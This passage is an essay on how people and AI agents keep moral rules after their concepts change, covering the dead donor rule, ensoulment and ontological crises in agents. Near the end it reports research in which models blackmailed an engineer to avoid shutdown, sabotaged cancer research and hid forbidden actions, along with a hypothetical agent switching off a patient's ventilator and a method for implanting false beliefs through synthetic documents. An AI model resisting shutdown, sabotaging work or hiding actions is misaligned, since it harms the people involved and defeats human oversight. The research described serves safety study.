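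When Altier, Boyle and Horgan took beliefs and contacts into account, marriage, children and work did not generally make people less likely to return in the short term. These may matter more for some people than for others. Jensen and colleagues compared 25 Americans who had left far-right extremism with 25 who had not. People who had been to prison but had no extremist relatives or partners left when they got help with problems such as addiction, mental illness and unemployment, whether or not they had become disillusioned. Such help made no difference for people who had extremist relatives or partners but had never been to prison. They left after becoming disillusioned and cutting those ties, often once they had found income and respect elsewhere. People with both a prison record and extremist relatives were the least likely to leave.

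Arguments seem to work best when they come from people's own experience. According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *Desistance from Right-Wing Extremism*, some of Simi's interviewees felt moral unease when they saw television coverage of the casualties of the Oklahoma City bombing. They still felt an ordinary horror at killing after years of following an ideology that justified it.

After leaving, some of the 89 former white supremacists argued with themselves. Darren, a truck driver in New Mexico, still had racist thoughts when another driver cut him off. He would tell himself that the man might be having a bad day, and "you're not that guy anymore". Teddy knelt and prayed, and said he had exchanged one idol for another, much as Koestler described ex-communists taking up a new addiction. Simi and colleagues report that these efforts had mixed results. They suggest that Jackson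 recovered from his outburst faster than Bonnie did from hers because he had been out longer and had a new identity as an activist, while she had found little else to base her self-respect on.

Time helps, but its effect is hard to separate from the effects of age and of what people do during that time. In the autobiographies, the probability of returning to terrorism peaked in the mid-to-late twenties and fell below 20% by age 45. Carter spent part of his nine years avoiding the Bible because he could read it only the way his group had taught him. He got rid of the hatred only after he learned to read the same passages differently.

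## Moral rules about life and death after the science changed

The dead donor rule forbids surgeons to take vital organs from living people. Doctors and lawmakers have kept the rule, but they had to decide again what "living" means after advances in medicine. They have treated the rule somewhat as Carter treated his Bible. This is rebinding, in which people revise the concept they first used to state a moral rule, then attach the old rule to the new concept.

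The rule was easy to apply as long as breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped together, because nobody had to say which of the three made a person alive. They stopped together because the brainstem drives breathing, the heart needs the oxygen that breathing supplies, and the brain dies within minutes if the heart stops. *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), a report by an ad hoc committee of the Harvard Medical School, recounts a case that the Supreme Court of Arkansas decided in 1958. A husband died at the scene of a car accident, and his wife died 17 days later without regaining consciousness. A petitioner argued that they had died at the same moment, because both had lost the power to will. The court refused to consider evidence for this, since "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

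### A patient on a ventilator

Breathing normally depends on the brainstem, but a mechanical ventilator can move air in and out of the lungs of someone whose brainstem no longer works. The heart may then keep beating, because it doesn't need signals from the brain. The French neurologists Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goullon described such patients in 1959 as "beyond coma", according to the President's Council on Bioethics' *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008).

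Suppose Ruth has had a massive brain haemorrhage. She doesn't respond to pain, her pupils don't react to light, and when doctors pause the ventilator she makes no effort to breathe. But her heart beats, her skin is warm and her wounds heal. Part of her brain still releases a hormone that controls how much urine her kidneys produce. The Hastings Center reports that about half of patients diagnosed as brain dead keep this function. Another patient, Paul, is in a vegetative state. He breathes on his own and sleeps and wakes, but shows no sign of awareness.

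| What death consists in | Ruth | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of circulation and breathing, with or without a machine | Alive | Alive |
| Loss of every function of the brain | Alive, because of the hormone | Alive |
| Loss of the brain functions that doctors test | Dead | Alive |
| Loss of both consciousness and the ability to breathe unaided | Dead | Alive |
| Loss of the body's integrated functioning | Alive | Alive |
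| Permanent loss of consciousness | Dead | Dead, if he will never regain it |

A surgeon who takes Ruth's heart obeys the dead donor rule under three of these definitions and breaks it under the other three. More tests would not settle the question, because her doctors could agree on every fact about her body and still disagree about whether she is alive.

### How the law came to count Ruth as dead

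In 1968, the Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat irreversible coma as death, and gave two reasons. Comatose patients were a burden on their families and on hospitals, where they occupied beds that others needed. Obsolete criteria for death could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. These are reasons to want patients like Ruth to count as dead, but they are not evidence that those patients are dead.

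The committee came closest to such evidence when it remarked that an organ which has stopped functioning for good is "for all practical purposes dead". This shows that Ruth's brain is dead, but people can outlive a dead kidney, so the committee would have to explain why they can't outlive a dead brain. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* makes the similar objection that a new definition of death must be based on a coherent concept of death. The committee also pointed out that a missing heartbeat used to be an accurate enough criterion because the brain soon died too. On this view, doctors had been detecting the death of the brain all along without knowing it.

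The committee advised doctors to declare a patient dead before switching off the ventilator, because otherwise they would be switching it off on someone the law still regarded as alive. In *Defining Death Anew*, Clinton (2025) explains that American doctors then had no generally accepted way to withdraw life support from a living comatose patient. A court provided one in 1976, when it ruled in the Karen Ann Quinlan case that a surrogate could decide to stop treatment. Hospitals could now free the bed without declaring the patient dead, so only one of the committee's two reasons for redefining death, the one about transplants, still required a new definition.

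Some surgeons acted before the committee's report appeared in August 1968. That May, a Black man named Bruce Tucker was taken to a hospital in Virginia with a brain haemorrhage after a fall. About twenty hours after he arrived, a transplant team removed his heart and kidneys. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. In 1972 a court cleared the surgeons on the grounds that the state of Tucker's brain meant he was already dead.

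Kansas passed the first law recognising brain death in 1970, at the request of a transplant programme. Critics objected that the law's references to transplants suggested donors might be declared dead by a different standard from everyone else. Other states worded their laws differently, so a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in the next. The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law from 1980, was meant to end this inconsistency, and a presidential commission defended it in a report the following year. Under the Act, a person is dead when either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain, including the brainstem, have irreversibly stopped.

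The commission compared the two standards to two windows into the same room. When a ventilator blocks the view through one, doctors must look through the other. The comparison assumes that both standards detect the same fact, but the commission avoided saying exactly what that fact was. Clinton shows that this was deliberate, because the drafters wanted every state to adopt the Act and feared that a philosophical commitment would lose them support. The Act is now law in 37 states.

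Supporters of the Act had a standard explanation. In 1981 the neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues argued that the brain integrates the body's activities, so a ventilated patient without a working brain is "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems". The commission added that the heart of an adult in this state usually stops within two to ten days, whatever doctors do. Both claims are about biology, so evidence could refute them.

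### Shewmon's evidence and the Council's new argument

Alan Shewmon, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, provided that evidence in 1998, when he collected reports of patients whose bodies had survived unexpectedly long after a diagnosis of brain death. *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions* gives his counts: 161 lasted a week, 67 two weeks, 32 four weeks, 15 two months and 7 more than six months. One boy lost all brain function to meningitis at age 4. He lived mostly at home with a ventilator and a feeding tube until his heart stopped at 24, and the autopsy found no identifiable nervous tissue inside his skull.

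In 2001 Shewmon noted that bodies kept on support after brain death can fight infections, heal wounds, keep their chemistry in balance and roughly maintain their temperature. Children in this state can grow and reach puberty. He concluded that the body's integration comes from all its parts working together, not from a single organ. A 2003 survey by other researchers found 11 pregnant women whom doctors had kept on support after brain death, for up to 107 days, to let the foetus develop.

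Bernat and the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks called these cases "anecdotes yearning for a denominator", and other critics suspected that doctors had misdiagnosed many of the patients. Misdiagnosis can hardly explain the boy with no brain tissue. The denominator, the total number of patients diagnosed, matters for predicting how long a typical patient would last, but a single genuine exception is enough to refute the claim that a body cannot stay integrated without a brain. Long survival might also be more common if hospitals did not almost always remove the organs or stop the ventilator soon after the diagnosis.

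In 2008, the President's Council on Bioethics conceded that Shewmon and others had persuasively challenged both of the facts that used to support the neurological standard. Most of its members nevertheless kept the standard, and many of them endorsed a new argument for it. They argued that an organism stays alive by its own work. It is open to its surroundings, can act on them to get what it needs, and has a drive to do so. In humans, consciousness or an effort to breathe shows that this work continues. By this argument, Ruth is dead because she shows neither, even though her body is still integrated. Paul is alive, and so is a conscious woman whose spinal injury prevents her from breathing.

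Ruth's immune system also responds to microbes from outside, and her gut absorbs food. The President's Council on Bioethics replied, in effect, that these are activities of parts, while the drive to breathe belongs to the whole organism. But her reaction to infection could also be said to belong to the whole organism, since it involves her blood, bone marrow and temperature. Singling out breathing and consciousness is a judgment about which functions matter most, which physiology alone does not determine.

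Christopher Pallis, the neurologist who did most to justify the British standard, openly based his choice of consciousness and breathing on culture. He told critics that Judeo-Christian culture had long regarded death as the departure of the conscious soul and the loss of the breath of life. The Council thought this reasoning depended too much on one culture, but arrived at the same two functions.

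People who replace a failed justification and keep the conclusion resemble Haidt's lawyer, who already knows what he wants to prove. In the Council's defence, the diagnosis had held up well. The Council reported that no patient correctly diagnosed with total brain failure had ever breathed unaided again or shown any sign of consciousness. If one did, doctors would have to say, by the Council's argument, that the patient was alive, so the new justification could still fail. A minority thought that nobody could be certain whether patients like Ruth were dead, and that surgeons should therefore wait until their hearts had stopped. They relied on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who advised in 1974 that where the border of life is unknown, we should "lean over backward toward the side of possible life".

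### Three other proposals

Some philosophers want a definition of death that depends even less on the body. Robert Veatch argued in the 1970s that consciousness is essential to human beings, so a person dies when it is permanently lost, even if the organism lives on. This would explain why Ruth's family might feel that she has gone. But it would also mean that Paul, who still breathes, is a corpse, and few people would bury someone in that state. The philosopher Elizabeth Linehan added that we can't know that consciousness has gone from a brain that still partly works, and that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person. The President's Council on Bioethics quotes an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about a third of patients in a chronic vegetative state.

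Following Jonas's advice would mean judging death by circulation again. If Ruth's family agreed, doctors would withdraw the ventilator, wait for her heart to stop, and only then remove her organs. *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation* describes how Christiaan Barnard's team did this for the first human heart transplant in December 1967, waiting five minutes after the donor's heart had stopped. The usual objection is that organs deteriorate without blood. By 2008, kidneys from such donors lasted about as well as those from brain-dead donors, but livers did not. A deeper difficulty is that death by this standard must be irreversible, and doctors could often restart a heart that stopped five minutes ago. They don't try, because the patient or family has refused further treatment, so the donor's condition may be irreversible only because of that decision.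 This makes circulation a weaker alternative to brain death than it first appears.

The physician Robert Truog and the bioethicist Franklin Miller would drop the requirement that donors be dead. They think patients like Ruth are alive, and that surgeons have been breaking the rule for decades while redefining death to hide it. They argue that doctors already cause deaths when they withdraw life support at a patient's request, and that taking organs does no further harm to a patient who has consented to donation and is certain to die soon or will never wake. The best objection is that once surgeons may end a life to obtain organs from someone who is "beyond harm", people who need organs have a reason to widen that category, and Paul would be an obvious candidate for inclusion. The Council also considered it wrong in itself to use a living human being merely as a means. Truog and Miller can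 answer that a donor who consents isn't being used merely as a means, but Ruth can no longer change her mind.

Surveys suggest that many people care less about the dead donor rule than this debate implies. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* summarises a 2015 study in which Nair-Collins and colleagues asked 1,096 Americans about an irreversibly comatose patient. Although the researchers stated explicitly that removing the organs would cause the patient's death, 71% agreed that such donation should be legal, and 76% of those generally willing to donate their organs said they would do so in this situation. In an earlier study in Ohio, a third of the public supported taking organs from patients they did not regard as dead.

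Professionals are more attached to the rule. In one survey of American intensive care doctors, 84% supported it in principle. The Canadian public was almost evenly divided, with 49% in favour of abandoning it. Nair-Collins's participants had nothing at stake when they answered a vignette about a stranger, and some may have thought of the patient as already dead, despite what the text said. The 71% is therefore good evidence that many people would tolerate a change in the law, but weaker evidence of what they would decide if the patient were their own daughter.

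### A stalled law and a restarted circulation

The Uniform Law Commission, which wrote the 1980 Act, began trying to revise it in 2020. *The Uniform Determination of Death Act is Being Revised* (2022) lists some of the questions it faced. One was whether to replace "irreversible" with "permanent", meaning that a function will not return because nobody will try to restore it. Another was what to do about patients like Ruth whose brains still release hormones. The Act requires the loss of all brain functions, but according to Scientific American, no country requires doctors to test for hormone release.

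One proposal would have brought the law into line with practice by replacing the law's requirement that all brain functions be lost with permanent coma, permanent loss of spontaneous breathing and permanent loss of brainstem reflexes. The National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Unacceptable Revisions to the Uniform Determination of Death Act* objected that a person in a coma is by definition alive. The commission stopped work indefinitely in the autumn of 2023 because it feared that states with different views of death would not adopt any revision. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, traces the deadlock to Shewmon's discovery that a body can live for years after the diagnosis. Once the commissioners understood this, they could not agree on why the patient was dead. The drafters of 1980 had reached agreement by leaving that question out, but too many people were now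 asking it for the commission to do the same.

A newer dispute concerns donors whose hearts have stopped. In normothermic regional perfusion, surgeons wait until doctors have declared the patient dead, then pump blood through the abdominal organs and sometimes the heart. This keeps the organs healthier, and more than 109,000 Americans are waiting for a transplant. The surgeons also clamp the vessels that lead to the head to keep blood out of the brain.

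In NPR's *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (2026), the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objects that doctors declare these donors dead because their circulation has stopped for good, and then a pump restarts it. In her view, surgeons are taking organs from "people who are no longer dead". AOPO's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion* (2026), a statement from the association of American organ procurement organisations, answers that the procedure begins only after doctors independent of the donation process have determined death. But the timing of the declaration doesn't settle whether it is still true once blood is flowing again.

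Clamping the arteries to the donor's head makes sense only if her life depends on her brain. If it depended on circulation, the clamps would be pointless, because most of her body has its circulation back. So surgeons use the stopped heart to establish that she has died, and they block blood flow to the brain to make sure that she stays dead. A defender can say that the stopped heart was only ever a sign that the brain would die. But five minutes without blood may not have destroyed the brain, and if it hasn't, the clamps help bring about the death that the doctors have already declared.

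The clamps have not always worked. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon, told NPR that teams had seen signs of life in donors when blood reached the brain. Magee (2026) explains in *A Message to the OPTN Community Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion* that the national transplant network set up a working group in October 2025 at the government's direction and issued a safety notice that November. On 6 November 2026 its board approved the first national policy on the procedure, which takes effect on 6 December. The policy requires surgeons to also cut the vessels above the clamps, so that any blood that leaks past drains away. Morgan doubts that this adds much protection, since most surgeons already do it. Raymond Lynch, who oversees transplantation for the federal government, considers the procedure safe and ethical if surgeons perform it properly. The policy reduces the risk that a donor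 regains consciousness but does not settle whether the donor was dead.

### When the soul enters the embryo

Catholics have faced a similar problem at the beginning of life. In the 13th century, Thomas Aquinas followed Aristotle in thinking that a soul organises a living body and gives it its powers. He thought a body could receive a rational soul only when it was developed enough, so the embryo first had a soul like a plant's, then one like an animal's, and received a human soul from God some weeks later. Aristotle had suggested about 40 days for boys and 90 for girls. Aquinas thought early abortion was a grave sin, but not homicide.

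Later discoveries disproved Aquinas's biology. In the 1870s biologists watched a sperm and an egg unite under the microscope, and biologists also found that the embryo directs its own development from the start. Many Catholic thinkers concluded that, by Aquinas's own principle, the soul could be there at conception. Pope Pius IX had already stopped distinguishing early from late abortion in the Church's penalties in 1869. In a 1974 declaration, the Vatican left the moment of ensoulment undecided but held that it is gravely wrong to risk killing a person. Jonas made the same argument about the end of life. Since 1987 the Vatican has taught that people must treat an embryo as a person from conception.

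Identical twins are hard to reconcile with the belief that each person receives a soul at conception. An embryo can split into two for about two weeks after conception. If it had a single, indivisible soul from the start, then either one twin keeps that soul and the other receives a new one, or the soul departs and both twins receive new ones. In either case, at least one twin's soul arrives after conception. If the embryo instead had two souls from the start, then a single embryo was two people. Norman Ford, a Catholic priest and philosopher, argued in 1988 that a human individual begins only when splitting is no longer possible.

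Ford's opponents reply that a flatworm cut in half can become two worms, yet it was certainly one worm beforehand, so an embryo's ability to divide does not show that it isn't an individual. This is a good argument about organisms but a weaker one about souls, because neither half of the worm has to inherit something indivisible. A believer can consistently hold that God gives the second twin a soul when the embryo splits, but must then give up the claim that every human soul arrives at conception.

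Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days, roughly when it can no longer split into twins and the first trace of the spine appears.

### Life without a vital force

The German biologist Hans Driesch, one of the last important vitalists, also drew the wrong conclusion from twinning. Vitalists believed that living things contain a force or principle that dead matter lacks. In 1891 Driesch separated the first two cells of a sea urchin embryo and found that each grew into a complete, smaller larva. He reasoned that no machine could do this after being cut in half, so something non-physical must guide development. Biochemists and geneticists gradually explained growth, inheritance and metabolism without such a force, and by the mid-20th century hardly any biologists believed in one.

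The rule against killing needed no new meaning when biologists gave up the theory of vital force. People had always recognised living things by what they do, such as breathing, moving and growing, and vital force was only a theory of how they do it. Giving up the theory did not change which creatures were alive. Ventilators changed little in the theory of how bodies work, but they produced patients who had some of the signs of life and not others. New kinds of cases seem to endanger a moral rule more than new explanations of old cases do.

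Vitalism, unlike its successors, implied that there was a definite answer to whether Ruth is alive, even if nobody could find it out, because she would either have the vital force or not. *How many ways can you die?* argues that biologists have several concepts of an organism, and therefore several kinds of biological death. If so, Jonas's border may not be hidden, because there may be no single border until people draw one. Someone who believes that death is the departure of the soul can still think there is a fact about whether Ruth is alive, although no test of her brain or heart would reveal it.

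### The same rule or a new one

Rebinding preserves a commitment most clearly when every case that people used to agree on is still decided the same way. Brain death passes this test because, before ventilators, nobody without a working brain kept breathing for long. Veatch's definition fails it because people have always regarded someone who breathes as alive. A surgeon who took Paul's heart under that definition would be following a new rule, though it would still have the old name.

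The test doesn't settle Ruth's case, since nobody had met a patient like her. The answer depends on why people wanted the rule. If they wanted to protect anyone who could still wake, suffer or recover, a rule based on brain death does everything the old one did, and refusing Ruth's heart to a dying patient would serve no purpose. If they wanted to ensure that nobody kills a living human being for the benefit of another, and Shewmon is right about Ruth's body, a rule based on brain death permits what it was meant to prevent. People could hold both reasons without noticing, because until the 1950s the two never led to different conclusions. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* considers setting biology aside and asking directly what moral status a patient like Ruth has. This would make the choice between the two reasons explicit, though many people would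 then find that they were no longer defending the dead donor rule.

By contrast, the Catholic prohibition of abortion still forbids almost the same acts, but the reason for forbidding early abortion has changed. The Church once condemned it as a sin short of homicide and now forbids it to protect a person. This change matters more in new cases, such as an embryo left over in a fertility clinic's freezer. Aquinas would have said that such an embryo had no human soul, but the Church now asks people to treat it as they would a child.

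People who choose a new definition of death also have interests. The Harvard committee said openly that it wanted to free hospital beds and obtain organs, and the Kansas law came from a transplant programme. Their definition could still be right, but patients have more reason to trust it if the people proposing it can say in advance what would make them abandon it. Donor consent is a further check. A woman who signs a donor card believing that her heart will have stopped for good has not clearly agreed to a pump that restarts her circulation, and a surgeon has to tell her about the pump to find out whether she would agree.

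## What the human evidence says about AI systems that revise their concepts

Doctors could argue for decades about what "dead" should mean because everyone agreed on who was dead in most cases. A computer program that chooses actions by evaluating them against a written goal may not have this advantage. If the goal mentions something that the program's new model of the world leaves out, the program can't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones until someone translates the goal into the new model's terms.

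An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world, and its utility function gives each possible state of that world a number for how desirable it is. If the agent replaces its ontology, its utility function may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), by Peter de Blanc, calls this an ontological crisis. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers specified through the movement of atoms. Atoms are not clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so if the agent adopts a quantum model, its new ontology may not include atoms.

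De Blanc rejects giving the agent a goal that refers only to its own inputs, such as a reward signal. Such a goal could avoid the problem, because the inputs stay the same when the agent's model changes. But programmers want the agent to change the world, and an agent that pursues only the signal may tamper with whatever produces it.

### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's own proposal translates the goal automatically, in five steps:

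1. Write the old and the new model in the same form. Each has a finite number of states, a table of probabilities for where each action leads, and a table of what the agent's sensors will show in each state.
2. Look for a translation, $\phi$, that matches each new state with one or more old states, giving a probability for each. Look also for a translation back, which de Blanc writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be an exact inverse.
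3. Use each model to imitate the other. For example, translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Adjust both translations until the total mismatch is as small as possible.
5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it translates into.

With $T^x$ for the table of where action $x$ leads, $A$ for the sensor table, and the subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the mismatch is

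$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words, because the tables in his printed formula have sizes that cannot be multiplied.)

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. According to the agent's old model, the corridor has four squares. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and gradually improved them, and the best of ten runs gave the matches below. For comparison, the last column shows a different goal, in which each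 step to the right was worth one more point in the old model.

| New square | Matching old square | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if every step right counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

With de Blanc's goal, the agent still goes to the right end, as most people would expect. With the other goal, the step from square 2 to square 3 is worth only half as much as the step from square 1 to square 2. The designers might have preferred four equal steps of 0.75, but the procedure can't account for that, because it compares the two models' predictions without using the reasons anyone wanted the agent to move right.

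De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. Every new state has to match some old state, so the method can never show that the goal referred to something that does not exist. This last limit matters for anyone who has lost a belief in God or the soul.

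The corridor is an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018), a blog post, points out that writers on the subject usually choose examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis. De Blanc suggested studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### Coins and warmth

In 2012 the computer engineer Wei Dai described a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains everyday objects such as coins, and its utility function refers to them. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function is written for a list of objects with shapes and colours, so when it receives particles instead, it produces an error that crashes the robot.

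The coins are still on the floor, so the robot has lost only its way of recognising them. For such cases, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposes in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* that when something we value turns out to consist of smaller parts, we should by default value those parts, arranged in that way, as much as we valued the whole. He imagines people who care about warmth for its own sake and learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or accept that the moving particles are the heat they always cared about.

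Yudkowsky offers this as advice and does not claim that people always follow it. He admits that consistency alone cannot justify the advice, because an agent that stopped caring about warmth would be as consistent as one that learned to care about moving particles. He argues that someone who is undecided and still likes warm summers has little reason to choose indifference.

The advice needs qualifying when the old belief was false. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric. Someone who had decided that caloric was what made warmth valuable could look for the nearest thing to it, perhaps electricity, but this would be silly. Yudkowsky recommends returning to the liking for warmth that came before the theory and attaching it to what heat really is. He applies the same reasoning to people who believed that goodness is whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God.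 They could despair, or find the closest thing to a God and obey that. He thinks most would prefer to return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted the theory.

### Is losing God an ontological crisis?

The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion took place, gives a believer's loss of faith as a clear human example of an ontological crisis. In that account, the believer's goals suddenly become obsolete, and the person goes through a deep crisis and has to rebuild a set of preferences. Few people in the studies of leaving religion went through anything so drastic.

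Dai doubts that loss of faith is an ontological crisis, or considers it at most a mild one. Someone who stops believing in God still believes in selves, other people and objects, so most of what they cared about is still there. Replacing people and objects with particles in their picture of the world would be a far greater change.

Dai's point explains why former believers usually manage, but the severity of a crisis depends more on how many of the agent's goals refer to the thing that has gone than on how much else is left in the world. A nun who stops believing in God loses the object of her vow to do his will, but the convent and the other sisters are still there, and if she also loves the sisters, she has something left to live for. An agent whose only goal was to do God's will would have no goal left after the same change in its ontology.

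Dai also observes that people do not rewrite their values when they learn physics. They keep their everyday concepts and add some rules for when to use the scientific ones. A nurse who learns how nerves carry signals goes on relieving pain without having to decide which movements of particles count as pain. If Dai is right, people have hardly ever rewritten their values as de Blanc's agent has to. The closest case is the redefinition of death, where doctors had to revise only one concept, for a small number of patients.

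An AI system could follow the nurse's example and keep the concept of a coin alongside its particle physics, provided that it could reliably tell which collections of particles are coins. Dai thinks the human approach may fail in a future where minds can be copied or merged, because concepts such as "person" would no longer apply clearly. Ventilators similarly made it unclear whether some patients were dead.

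### An agent that protects souls

Suppose designers tell an agent to protect beings with souls. The agent identifies these beings by their speech and purposeful movement, but then learns that souls don't exist. The designers mainly wanted to protect anyone who can suffer, but they never explained why souls mattered to them.

The agent is responsible for a building that contains Maria, Omar and a mannequin. Maria is walking down a corridor and talking on the phone. Omar is awake and in pain, but he is completely paralysed, cannot speak, and breathes with a ventilator. The mannequin stands in a shop and turns toward customers and chats with them, but it feels nothing.

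| Response to learning that there are no souls | Maria | Omar | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Unprotected | Unprotected | Unprotected |
| Protect whatever shows the old signs of a soul | Protected | Unprotected | Protected |
| Protect what the designers cared about | Protected | Protected | Unprotected |

An agent that stops protecting anyone can still be dangerous if it has other goals. Suppose the designers also told the agent in the building to save electricity. Once it has no souls to protect, saving electricity is its only remaining goal, which gives it a reason to turn off Omar's ventilator. LessWrong's wiki suggests that an AI that could no longer make sense of the world would pose no threat. That is true of Dai's robot, which crashed, but not of this agent. Ivan Karamazov's claim that everything is permitted without immortality would be accurate for this agent, though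 it describes human unbelievers poorly.

De Blanc's procedure would have the agent protect, roughly, whatever shows the old signs, since it matches new states with old ones that behave alike. The agent was already failing Omar before it changed its mind, because it saw no signs of a soul in him. At that time, a designer could have corrected it by telling it that Omar had a soul too. This correction no longer works once speech and movement have become the goal itself, because Omar doesn't speak or move, and so the agent is making no mistake by the new standard.

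An agent that protects what its designers cared about treats all three correctly, but it has to find out what that was. The designers may not know, or may disagree. One may have valued souls because beings with souls can suffer, and another because God made them. They would agree about Maria and Omar but disagree about a patient in a permanent coma. The agent could ask them and meanwhile keep protecting everyone who might matter, since guarding a mannequin for a week does much less harm than switching off Omar's ventilator.

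Going back to the feelings behind a mistaken theory has risks too. Yudkowsky notes that the Christian belief that God created souls equal seems to have helped turn people against slavery. An agent that discarded every moral principle people reached partly through a false belief might discard equal rights. He leaves open which principles an AI should keep, and lists arguments for several answers. One argument is that most moral theories people have constructed are incoherent or evil, so an AI that preserved all of them would end up with a mess.

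### What protects people and might not protect a machine

People who give up a belief usually have other reasons to behave as they did before. Sam, the Mennonite boy, had another reason not to steal. Former believers can feel sorry for the victim of a theft, fear the police, or be used to paying for things. The agent in the building, however, had only one reason to protect Maria.

Human beliefs rarely change all at once, whether people are leaving a religion or reading arguments against free will. Researchers have therefore seldom observed the complete loss of a belief, and we know less than it seems about how values survive one. An engineer, however, can completely remove a concept from an AI agent in one update by replacing the agent's model of the world.

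Other people also help to keep someone honest. A man who loses his faith still has neighbours, an employer and courts that expect him to keep his promises, and most of them did not change their beliefs when he did. A company may run thousands of copies of one AI system, and if the same update changes a belief in all of them, no copy still holds the old one. Human overseers could take the neighbours' place, but only if they notice what the system is doing and can stop it.

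These protections make values more likely to survive in people than in a machine that acts on a single stated goal. The good behaviour of former believers therefore does not show that such a machine would be safe.

### Language models have no written goal

Today's language models differ from de Blanc's agent because nobody writes a utility function for them. Developers train a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, by gradually changing those numbers until its output resembles the training text or earns high scores. A trained model may tend both to refuse to help with theft and to explain that theft harms people. It may have learned both tendencies from the same texts, without the refusal depending on the explanation. Haidt suspected that people's moral judgments, too, may not depend on the reasons they give for them.

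*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compares the values that appear in the reasoning of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with those in the dialogue it then writes. It uses the ten values in Schwartz's scheme, as the American youth study did. Across all ten, only 47% of the values in the reasoning reappeared in the dialogue. The share was 68% for security and 17% for power. About 94% of the values in the dialogue had already appeared in the reasoning. A value missing from the dialogue may still have influenced it, just as a person can think hard about safety and then write a polite message that never mentions safety. Still, a list of the values in a model's reasoning is a poor guide to those it will express.

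Written reasons matter more during training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, where they might, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

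A much smaller set of examples, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma and was never tempted itself, worked just as well. Training on examples very close to the test had raised test scores without improving the model's behavior in a broader assessment, but the model trained on advice did best in that assessment too. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

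These results make it likely that models learn good conduct better when the training text explains it. But the better examples may have differed in other ways, since the instructions used to produce them also required the assistant to be honest and respect human decisions. A reason can also help form a habit without supporting it afterwards. A child who learned honesty from stories about hell may still be honest as an adult who doesn't believe in hell. Kutasov and colleagues did not try to refute the reasons they had taught.

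The researchers did find one belief that may support a model's conduct, the belief that it is Claude. In a test that involved sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Some of its good behaviour seems to depend on playing the character called Claude. Models trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. If a model's conduct does depend on which character it is playing, a change in its concept of itself could affect that conduct more than a refutation of its moral arguments would.

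Developers might miss such a change if they only read what a model writes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. His team at Anthropic studies what happens inside models, and he expects this work to become more important as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. The team already uses these methods to investigate misconduct by models, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

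### Implanting false beliefs

Researchers can change what a language model believes far more thoroughly than psychologists have changed people's beliefs by having them read a few pages of Francis Crick. In this research, a model believes something if it answers and acts as though it were true, which leaves open whether models have beliefs in the way people do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of implanting a false fact. They put a persuasive text in the model's instructions, directly altered the numbers that seem to store the fact, or trained the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted.

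One of the 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Besides asking the model about cakes, the researchers had it write software for an oven and estimate how much a bakery spends maintaining its equipment, to see whether the false temperature affected the result. They told it that it had just received false training and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Finally, they trained simple classifiers to tell from the model's internal activity whether it represented a statement as true or false.

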